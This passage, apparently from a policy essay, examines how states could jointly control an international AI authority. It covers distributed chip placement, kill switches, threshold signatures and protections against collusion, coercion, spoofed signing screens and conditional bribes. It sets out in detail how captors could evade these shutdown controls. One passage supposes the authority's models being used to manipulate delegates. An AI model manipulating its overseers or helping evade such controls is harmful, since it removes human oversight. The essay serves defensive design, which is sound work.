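In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its government considered how an international body might control them. Two groups of officials and experts, led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, set out a plan in the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant that could turn it into material for bombs.

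The planners didn't expect this authority to be able to defend a plant against its host country, since a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. Instead, the authority's charter would spread plants and stockpiles among nations, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, others would still have similar ones on theirs. The planners also wanted to keep stockpiles small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs, so that a nation that seized them would have more work to do before it could make a weapon.

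Spreading the plants would remove much of the reason to seize them, though it wouldn't stop a seizure. A seizure would also clearly signal warlike intent, and the other nations would have the means to respond.

The same approach could work for AI chips, but it is dangerous for model weights. To hold something similar to what a captor could seize, each host would need a usable copy of the model, which would defeat any rule that six of nine founders must agree to unlock it. The states should therefore balance the chips among the hosts and keep the weights locked.

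The move to international control would have taken years, during which the existing plants would have stayed in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as an advantage, because the United States would be in a favourable position if the plan broke down. Other governments had less reason to be reassured by this. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch amended its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the amended plan, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's note on the report (Acheson, 1946).

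### Centrifuges that break when someone stops them

Sixty years later, John Thomson, a former British diplomat, and Geoffrey Forden, a former UN weapons analyst, proposed a uranium enrichment plant on Iranian soil that Iran and Western governments would own and run together, even though those governments distrusted Iran (*Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, 2006). Such a plant makes fuel for power stations, but its owners could also use it to make material for bombs.

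Most workers on each shift would be non-Iranians, and only people from the countries behind Urenco, a European enrichment company, would handle the sensitive parts of its centrifuges. The centrifuges would also contain self-destruct mechanisms, which Forden and Thomson explained in a defence magazine quoted by Lewis (2006) in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*. Operators normally leave the rotors spinning permanently, but anyone modifying the plant to make bomb material would have to stop them. Stopping a rotor would destroy a bearing that is very difficult to manufacture, or smash the whole rotor into its casing. Iran would then need many years of development work to use the centrifuges.

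This design needs no shutdown order or vote, because the captor's next step triggers the mechanism. It is harder to copy in a data centre, where a captor may not need to modify anything. Chips that run the authority's model for its members can run the same model for whoever seizes them. The closest equivalent is Petrie's chip, which loses its remaining permit when the power goes off, but a captor could still use it where it is.

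In The Forward's *Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, Thomson and Forden admitted that Iran could seize the plant, but thought it unlikely. That would mean taking the property of powerful governments and announcing a race for the bomb long before Iran had one. Critics also feared that Iran would use the plant to hide secret work. Thomson answered in an open letter that international staff would make both secret work and seizure harder.

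The argument about seizure is reasonable for uranium but much weaker for AI. Iran would have been vulnerable to retaliation while it built and tested a weapon, whereas a government that seized a data centre might have a working model the same day.

Nobody built the plant, so the self-destruct mechanism remains untested. Less destructive methods have a discouraging record. According to FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015), North Korea took less time than expected to reverse many of the steps it had taken to disable its nuclear facilities. Analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security couldn't think of any way to disable Iran's centrifuges that would take more than six months to undo. States should therefore ask how long a captor would need to repair a disabled chip, as well as whether the chip would stop working.

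### Half the computers in one country

Forethought's plan would put half of the project's computing capacity in the United States. MacAskill argues that this would make the project more attractive to Washington, and that the United States generally has cheaper electricity than the other likely founding countries and can expand its supply more easily. The draft treaty places the other half in "a Founding Member country or countries", so a single founder could host all of it. Suppose instead that the other eight founders split that half equally, each hosting 6.25% of the total.

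| What happens | Capacity left to the authority | Capacity in American hands |
|---|---|---|
| One of the eight cuts off its site | 93.75% | None |
| Four of them do | 75% | None |
| All eight do | 50%, all of it on American soil | None |
| The United States seizes its half | 50% | 50% |
| It does so with the support of its four Five Eyes partners | 25% | 75%, including the partners' sites |

If all eight smaller founders act together, they can halve the authority's capacity. A large training run that would have taken three months would then take six, but they couldn't prevent it. The United States can halve the capacity by itself.

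By the standard of 1946, the plan barely passes if the other eight founders stay united, because neither side would have more computing than the other. It fails if the Five Eyes act as a bloc, because they could finish the three-month run in four months, while the remaining four founders would need a year. To keep the Five Eyes below half of the computing, the treaty could allow each of them 9% and each of the chip-supply states 13.75%. This would be safer, but the United States would be unlikely to accept 9%.

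### Putting each state's chips on someone else's soil

MacAskill credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the milder version of the kill switches, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The effect depends on where each founder's chips are, which MacAskill's note doesn't specify.

If every state keeps its chips at home, the threat to destroy them is nearly useless against an American seizure. The other eight states could destroy their half of the chips, but the United States would still have its half and no competition, so the eight would do better to leave theirs running.

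The variant works much better if every data centre holds the same mix of the owners' chips. Suppose the United States owns half of all the chips, each of the other eight founders owns 6.25%, and half of all the chips are on American soil. The other eight then own half of the chips there, or 25% of the total. If the United States seized the data centres on its soil, the other eight could destroy their chips there, which would leave it with 25%. It could retaliate by destroying its own chips abroad, which would leave the other eight with 25% as well. If only the four chip-supply states destroyed their chips, the United States would keep 37.5%.

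An order to destroy chips inside a captured building might never arrive, so it would be safer for each owner to sign expiring permits that its own chips need to run. The owner could also restart chips it had stopped by mistake. Each state could withdraw its share without anyone else's agreement but could not stop more than that share on its own, so a frightened or hacked government could do only limited damage.

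### When work can move

These percentages matter only if the authority needs most of its capacity. If every site stores a copy of the software and model weights, and the authority can move work to any site still running, the hosts can stop a task only by leaving too little capacity for it.

| Share of capacity the task needs | If the United States cuts off its site | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
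| 5% | All eight others must also do so | The others can't stop the task |
| 20% | Five others must also do so | The others can't stop the task |
| 60% | Nobody else needs to | Seven others must cut off theirs |
| 90% | Nobody else needs to | Two others must cut off theirs |

In the 20% row, if the United States and four other states cut off their sites, the remaining four sites still provide 25%. If one more state cuts off its site, that falls to 18.75%, which is too little.

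Enforcement probably belongs near the top of the table, because checking permits and comparing records of chip use should take far less computing than training a model. In this example, enforcement would continue until 95% of the capacity was gone or something else failed, such as the network. This would protect well against a violator that cuts off its own data centre to escape detection, but other hosts would find it almost impossible to stop a captured authority by cutting off their own data centres.

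The eight smaller founders can't stop a task that needs half of the capacity or less while the American site is running, so the site's location gives the United States a veto over stopping such work. Because a shutdown must not depend on American consent, the states would need chip permits or some other control inside the American site.

Copying the weights to every site also creates more opportunities for theft. If each host independently had a 2% chance of seizing its site in a given decade, the chance of at least one seizure would be 17% with nine hosts and 6% with three. The states could therefore keep the monitoring software at every site but store the most capable models at only a few, in countries that rarely act together. Fewer governments could then seize one of these models, but fewer would also have to cut off their sites to stop it from running.

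### Training across borders

Developers long had good reason to put all the chips for a training run in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange data. If several distant data centres can train a model together, the states can spread out the computers without giving up large training runs.

In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and then the sites combine their changes. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, and the links between sites carry 400 billion bits per second. Sending a full set of changes takes 40 seconds. If one step of training takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange changes after every step, the run takes five times as long as it would without exchanges. If they exchange changes after every 100 steps, it takes only 4% longer. But the copies diverge between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same data.

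Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, expect that a partnership of mid-sized powers will be able to connect data centres across borders for some of its training. They point to a French and British collaboration as evidence that countries can pool computing without depending on a single operator. But they recommend a few core sites, fewer than the number of member states, because concentrated computing will keep a slight performance advantage and the sites would bring together enough talented people.

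Training across borders doesn't by itself give each host a veto, because if one site leaves, the others have full copies of the model and can continue a little more slowly. The states could create a veto by placing different layers of the model in different countries, so that every calculation had to pass through all of them. Any host could then stop the run, but a broken cable would stop it too, and sending data constantly between countries would be slow. This might suit a rare and especially dangerous training run, but would be a poor way to provide an everyday service.

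The method also matters after a seizure, because eight governments with 6.25% each can match the American half only if they can combine their computers quickly. They should therefore practise training together beforehand, without the American site.

### Where the computers are now

An authority that took over existing data centres would start with its computing power split very unevenly between host states. In May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. For October 2025, Abecassis and colleagues count the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six members of the G7 combined. If an authority used all the known clusters in the G7, 93% of its capacity would be in the United States.

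These figures leave out a great deal, since they add up to about 1.4 million, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world's total AI capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s. If researchers miss more clusters in some countries than in others, the real shares could be quite different. But newer counts also show a large American lead. Liang's *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so largest AI data centres in operation or under construction in July 2026 were in China.

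Computing in general is less concentrated. Wu Hequan, a Chinese engineer, put the American share of all computing capacity at 46% and the Chinese share at 21% (quoted in Li, 2026, *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*).

To place half of its computers outside the United States, the authority would have to build a lot of capacity abroad or use only a small part of the American capacity. The European Union plans five very large sites with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if the authority got all five, they would hold only about half as many chips as the known American clusters did in 2025, though the newer chips would be more powerful.

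A data centre may also belong to a company from another country. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI. A German government could cut the power to an American company's data centre in Germany, but it might be unable to keep the machines running if the company withdrew its staff and software. This weakens the remedy of 1946, because similar facilities in other countries are of little use after a seizure if the captor can disable them remotely. The other founders would need their own engineers and the legal right to operate the machines without the owner.

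Technology companies are considering moving some of their computing out of the United States, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want to host it, according to AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer*. Governments that host these data centres will be able to cut off computing that American companies depend on, with or without a treaty.

### Buildings that the police may not enter

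A treaty could make it illegal for a host to enter the authority's data centre. Estonia signed such an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017. It keeps copies of important government data on servers in Luxembourg, whose police may not enter the server room without Estonia's permission. People call this a "data embassy", because the protection resembles that of a diplomatic building.

Legal immunity protects an authority from local courts and police searches, but it can't stop a government that is willing to break the agreement. In 1979 militants occupied the American embassy in Tehran, and Iran's government let them stay even though international law required it to protect the building. Estonia's main concern is also different. It wants its data to survive an attack on Estonia, and it has little reason to fear Luxembourg.

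The treaty creating an AI authority should separate the power to enter its building from the power to disconnect its computers. It could forbid the host state to enter or give orders to the staff, but expressly allow it to cut the electricity and network after giving the other states its reasons. A host that thought the authority had been captured could then act legally without touching the machines. If its police entered anyway, the other states would have a clear warning, much as the planners of 1946 expected the seizure of an atomic plant to provide.

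The states could also make a site depend on a neighbouring country for power. A data centre in the northern United States might take all its electricity from Canada and have no connection to the American grid. American police could enter the site and Canadian police couldn't, but the Americans couldn't keep the power on if Canada cut it. The treaty would have to forbid a local connection, and inspectors would have to check that there wasn't one.

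Cutting off electricity works better against large-scale computing than small-scale computing. A very large data centre can use a billion watts, and it would take about 500 mobile generators of two million watts each to replace that. But 50 chips, which might be enough to run a stolen model, use about 60,000 watts at 1,200 watts per chip. One generator on a trailer could supply them. Many data centres also have batteries and enough diesel to run for a day or more, so to stop the computers quickly, a host would have to block fuel deliveries and disable the generators as well.

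### Remote sites within range of missiles

The 2026 plan that would let about 30% of members trigger an off-switch would gather most of the computers at one or a few monitored sites, whereas the planners of 1946 favored spreading facilities widely. The sites would be remote enough for states to bomb as a last resort without killing many civilians. The plan also suggests installing destruction devices in the main clusters in advance.

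Concentrating the computers at one site gives inspectors fewer buildings to watch, and it puts any hidden project at a disadvantage if nearly all the good chips are there. Other states could also attack the site without a vote or the organization's cooperation, so this option could work even after someone had captured every official channel. But if the host government seized the site, the other states would have no similar facility, and they would have to choose between accepting the seizure and attacking the host's territory.

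Only a few states could carry out such an attack, which would make them the real key holders. Others might formally share an off-switch but would depend on a nuclear-armed state to act if the switch failed. The host could treat the attack as the start of a war and might respond with nuclear weapons if it had them. An attack based on bad intelligence would do the same damage as a justified one.

The plan offers two answers, neither very convincing. The first is that governments would bomb a site only after trade restrictions, cyberattacks and sabotage had failed. That would be too slow in the most dangerous case, because the missiles would probably arrive after the captor had copied the weights. The second is that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking nuclear retaliation. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, and Ukraine was not destroying something that Russia expected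 to give it a decisive lead over every other country.

Enemies may attack data centres whether or not a treaty provides for it. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target them to harm their rivals. Destroying a site would reduce the authority's capacity as much as its host pulling out, but nobody could switch the site back on. Under MacAskill's distribution, losing three of the smaller sites would leave 81.25% of the capacity, while losing the American sites would leave half. The American half should therefore be spread across several places on separate power lines, even though one government could still seize all of it.

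## Guarding against collusion, coercion and deceived key holders

Dividing keys and computers among nine countries gives real protection only if the governments decide separately and know what they are signing. A secret deal, a bribe, a threat or a screen that shows false information can defeat the arrangement without anyone breaking the cryptography. Porechna concedes that bribing or coercing enough members defeats every threshold system, because the threshold is "an assumption about member independence".

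### Agreements that leave no trace

If six of nine states agree in secret, they can do anything that six signatures allow. With FROST, the other three may never learn which six signed, because any large enough group produces a signature that fits the same public key. The signers could add their names to the order, but they could just as easily add someone else's. Boneh, Partap and Rotem point out in *Proactive Refresh for Accountable Threshold Signatures* that this would let a guilty group frame an innocent one.

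Cryptographers call a threshold signature private if it hides who signed and accountable if it identifies the signers. Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, give the example of a bank where three of five executives must approve a transfer. If the transfer turns out to be fraudulent, the bank will want to know which three approved it.

The simplest accountable method is for each state to sign separately. Its main drawback is that the states can't renew their keys without changing the public keys in every machine. Boneh and colleagues avoid this by having the holders create new accountable keys at each renewal and certify them with a second, joint key that never changes. But all the holders must take part in the certification, so one state could delay a renewal by staying away.

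Accountability also exposes states that sign a shutdown order to possible retaliation from whoever controls the authority. Boneh and Komlo designed a signature that hides the signers from the public but lets anyone with a secret tracing key identify them. Several parties can share the tracing key. Whoever runs the computer that combines the signers' contributions can also see who signed, so the authority's staff shouldn't run it. This type of signature would suit shutdown orders, but the signers' names should be public from the start when the order is to load a new model or change the firmware, because secrecy there would mainly protect conspirators.

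A group that pools its shares of the key to the model weights may leave no signature at all. In the earlier 3-of-5 example, states 1, 2 and 3 had shares of 20, 0 and 15. Together they can calculate the key, and also everyone else's share. State 4's, for instance, is

20 − 3 × 0 + 3 × 15 = 65 = 3 (modulo 31)

The three could sell the shares of states 4 and 5 along with only one of their own, so a whistleblower who reported the sale would accuse two innocent governments. More careful conspirators would sell the complete key, which does not reveal who assembled it. Boneh, Partap and Rotem call this a risk-free profit in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*.

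Their remedy is to build the keys so that an investigator can test a decryption program sold by conspirators and identify at least one of its makers, without seeing how the program works inside. The investigator first needs a copy, probably from a whistleblower. Conspirators could also keep the program to themselves and decrypt files for a fee, which the method isn't designed to trace. A group too small to use the key can also sell a device that needs only one or two more shares. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) studies ways to trace these devices.

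### When more guards make a place less safe

States worried about conspiracy might add more key holders or inspectors. Sagan, who wrote about the always/never dilemma, warned against a similar reaction after the attacks of September 11, when many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarizes his three reasons and adds examples:

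- Backups often share a cause of failure. A DC-10 airliner had redundant hydraulic lines, but one accident destroyed the part of the fuselage that held all three.
- People rely on one another. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because of switches installed upside down, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews.
- People who feel safer take more risks. Drivers with seat belts may drive faster.

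Any of these could happen at an AI authority. Nine states holding keys might all buy the same signing device. Each might only skim a firmware update because it assumed the other eight were reading it closely. They might also approve a more dangerous model because they trusted the off-switch to stop it.

How much people rely on one another makes a great difference. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, tested Sagan's assumption that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn also tried milder assumptions, under which each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. If any one guard is enough to stop an attack, the whole force has these chances of success:

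| Guards | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each loses 15% per colleague | Each loses 5% per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | over 99% |

Nobody knows which column is closest to the truth. Bunn found the first column implausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards. Bunn also noted that a bigger force has advantages too, since it has enough people for a two-person rule and one traitor among 20 guards does less harm than one among five.

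The states can reduce shirking by naming two governments as responsible for each part of an update, and by collecting every state's findings before sharing any of them. They could also plant harmless errors in the code to measure how many each team finds. This would take extra engineers, and someone would have to check that every planted error was removed.

Organizations also tend to underestimate conspiracies. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, by Bunn and Sagan, cites a survey in which no nuclear security expert considered a plot by several insiders highly credible, yet such plots made up about 10% of the crimes in one database. In another count, guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. In 1984, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi received extra protection against outside attackers, but two of her own bodyguards killed her.

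### Five keys within reach of one company

Ronin is a cryptocurrency network that the company Sky Mavis built for an online game. In 2022, nine computers called validators approved transfers across the "bridge" that connected Ronin to the Ethereum network. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of them. On 23 March, attackers obtained five signatures and took cryptocurrency worth about $600 million.

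Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. Another belonged to a separate organization, Axie DAO. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that in November 2021, when the network was overloaded, Axie DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so the attackers could obtain all five signatures they needed once they were inside Sky Mavis's systems. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, they got in by deceiving a single employee. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus, a group of North Korean hackers.

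The thieves had to compromise five Ronin validators, but breaching one company was enough to do it. Ronin had no proper system for tracking large outflows, so the theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user complained that a withdrawal had failed.

Ronin raised the threshold to eight and planned to add many more validators. This is reasonable for withdrawals, since a delayed payment does less harm than a theft. For a shutdown, an eight-of-nine rule would let any two states block the shutdown of a captured authority. Extra key holders help only if the same organization doesn't control them. Boneh and colleagues suggest that regularly renewing key shares could have made the theft harder, but renewal wouldn't have removed the forgotten permission.

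A small state might make a similar mistake by letting an ally's technicians run its signing device during a staff shortage. The treaty could make every such permission expire after 30 days. The states could also hire a team each year to find the smallest number of people or organizations through which an attacker could reach three keys. The team's report would be valuable to an attacker, so each state should receive only the part about its own defences.

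### Valid signatures on the wrong transaction

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, in what news reports called the largest cryptocurrency theft ever. At least three people had to approve a transfer from the wallet, according to *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025). The signers approved this one, but the attackers had altered what they saw on their screens. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* traces the deception to the interface of Safe{Wallet}, the outside product Bybit used to collect approvals. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said all the signers had seen the correct address, according to Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security*.

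A higher threshold would have helped little, because additional signers using the same interface would probably have seen the same false display. Key-holding states therefore need signing devices from different suppliers, but it is easy to misjudge how the number of suppliers affects the risk. Suppose a shutdown requires three signatures, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance per year of a compromise that affects all its devices.

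| How the nine states buy their devices | Chance per year that attackers can misuse at least three |
|---|---|
| All from one supplier | 1% |
| From three suppliers, three states each | 3% |
| From five suppliers, at most two states each | 0.1% |
| From nine suppliers | 0.008% |

Three suppliers are worse than one here, because compromising any of the three would give an attacker enough keys. No supplier should equip enough states to meet the threshold. Using more suppliers gives engineers more designs to examine and raises the chance that at least one has a flaw. With nine suppliers, the chance that at least one state's device is compromised rises to almost 9%.

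Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar precaution for AI chips, pairing processors from rival blocs. They think the plan could still work even if this doubled the overhead from 5% to 10%. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the result, as long as the blocs didn't collude.

Delegates should also check each order on a second device that never connects to the authority's network. They should telephone one another to compare a short code calculated from the order. For loading a model or changing firmware, the states can add a waiting period in which another team repeats the check. A shutdown order shouldn't have to wait, because delay helps a captor and the states can reverse a mistaken shutdown.

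### Threats against people

In 2004, thieves took £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Two managers had to work together to open the vault, so the thieves, dressed as policemen, went to the managers' homes and took their families hostage. As Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can prevent people from acting to protect their families.

The two-person rule only forced the gang to threaten two families instead of one. An attacker who wanted one state's key share would have to threaten officials in different ministries. Getting three shares would require doing this in three countries at once, which would be difficult for a gang but perhaps not for a government. The states should guard the officials' families as well as the officials, although doing so for many years is expensive and intrusive.

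They could also give each official a second PIN that appears to work but produces an invalid contribution and raises an alarm. However, an attacker who knew about this PIN might keep the hostages until the machines had carried out the order, and a nervous official might enter it by mistake in a real emergency.

### How to buy nine votes for the price of none

An authority that controls access to the best AI models can reward or punish governments one at a time. It could offer one state early access to a new model and quietly slow down another's service, while giving up almost nothing itself.

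Suppose a government has captured the authority. Any three of nine states can shut it down, so the captor needs at least seven to refuse. Each state expects to lose $10 billion if the machines keep running, so bribing seven of them to refuse would cost more than $70 billion.

The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 that a briber who makes the right conditional promises can pay far less. The captor could offer every state $10 million for refusing to sign, and promise $11 billion instead if exactly two others sign, so that the refusal is what prevents the shutdown. A state then faces these results:

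| Other states that sign | If this state signs | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | Loses $10 billion | Loses $10 billion, gains $10 million |
| Two | Loses nothing | Loses $10 billion, gains $11 billion |
| Three or more | Loses nothing | Gains $10 million |

Refusing is better in every row, so all nine refuse. The captor pays $90 million in total and never has to pay the $11 billion. The nine states together lose $90 billion.

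The trick works only if governments believe that the captor could and would pay $11 billion. It could also fail if they refused bribes on principle, or saw what was happening and agreed to sign together. But the example shows that a bribe can be far smaller than the harm it causes, and that a state may accept one because it expects the others to do the same.

Simultaneous signing isn't enough to prevent this, because each state is better off refusing whatever the others do. But simultaneous signing does stop a captor from approaching the states one at a time and showing each that the previous ones have refused.

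Secret signing is much more effective. If the captor can't tell who refused, it can only promise to pay if no shutdown happens. It would then have to promise at least seven states more than $10 billion each, which brings the total back above $70 billion. For this to work, a state must be unable to prove that it refused. The numbered signing device that Aarne and Petrie suggest for detecting conflicting approvals would be a drawback, because it could help a state prove to the captor that it hadn't signed.

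Penalties raise the price of a bribe by the expected fine. If the states have a 20% chance of discovering a bribe and the fine is $100 million, the captor has to add only about $20 million to each offer. The fine would have to be almost $40 billion to make the conditional bribes cost $70 billion. Losing its key and its access to the authority's models might deter a government more than any fine it would realistically pay.

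The treaty should also set each member's access to the models by a public formula, which would remove the easiest bribe, an offer of more access. Any exception for a single state would need six signatures. This would slow the authority down when it had a good reason to restrict a violator's access, but it would make private rewards and punishments much harder to arrange.

### Arguments from the authority's own models

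A captor with the world's best models might try to talk delegates out of a shutdown. The captor could use the models to give each delegate a different argument and answer objections immediately.

The captor might also work slowly, slanting the answers officials get when they use the models for ordinary tasks. Officials might not notice, because no single answer would need to mention the off-switch.

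A delegate who can consult colleagues and intelligence reports should be harder to persuade than someone deciding alone. But in a crisis, delegates may have little time to check a convincing case. They should have someone argue the opposite case and decide without using the authority's own models, even though those models may provide the best analysis available.

Each state could also write down its reasons for signing or refusing. Published reasons would make a bribed or manipulated decision harder to defend, but they would reveal who had signed and perhaps expose intelligence sources. The states could instead keep the reasons sealed until they use the tracing key.

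### Knowing when to sign

A government that is honest, unafraid and properly equipped may still not sign, because it can't tell whether anything is wrong. If its only information comes from the authority, someone who has captured the authority can keep sending reassuring reports.

One alarm is rarely enough to justify a shutdown. Suppose there is a 1% chance in a given year that someone has captured the authority. A monitoring system raises an alarm in 90% of captures, but also has a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year without a capture. After one alarm, the chance of a capture is only 15%. If a second, independent system also raises an alarm, the chance is 77%, and with a third it is 98%. But if three governments are all relying on the first system's alarm, the chance is still 15%.

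Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to look for attempts to evade AI chip controls and report them to an international body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology. This would help against a hidden project in a rival country. It is less reassuring for a small state that gets most of its intelligence from a powerful ally, because that ally might be the captor.

Smaller states could share the cost of stationing their own inspectors at every data centre, with a communications line that the host doesn't control. The inspectors should watch the machines directly as well as check for broken seals. Bunn and Sagan describe a study in which testers defeated all 120 types of seal they tried, in about five minutes on average, without the usual inspection detecting it.

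A captor would probably expel the inspectors or cut their communications, so the states should agree in advance how to respond if reports stop. For example, they could agree that six hours of missed reports from two states' inspectors at the same site is enough on its own to justify a temporary shutdown. Storms and broken cables would cause some false alarms, but without such a rule, governments might spend the most important hours asking one another for proof.

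Rehearsals would show whether delegates sign when they should. American nuclear sites stage mock attacks with equipment similar to laser tag, and Bunn considers these tests enormously valuable, even though the guards know when they will take place. Key-holding states could run exercises with realistic evidence, some of it false, and record how many delegates signed when they should have and how many when they shouldn't have. The exercises would take officials' time, and a captor could learn from leaked results which governments were likely to hesitate. But the states would also get a measured figure to replace the guess that each has an 80% chance of signing, and they could use it to reconsider the threshold.
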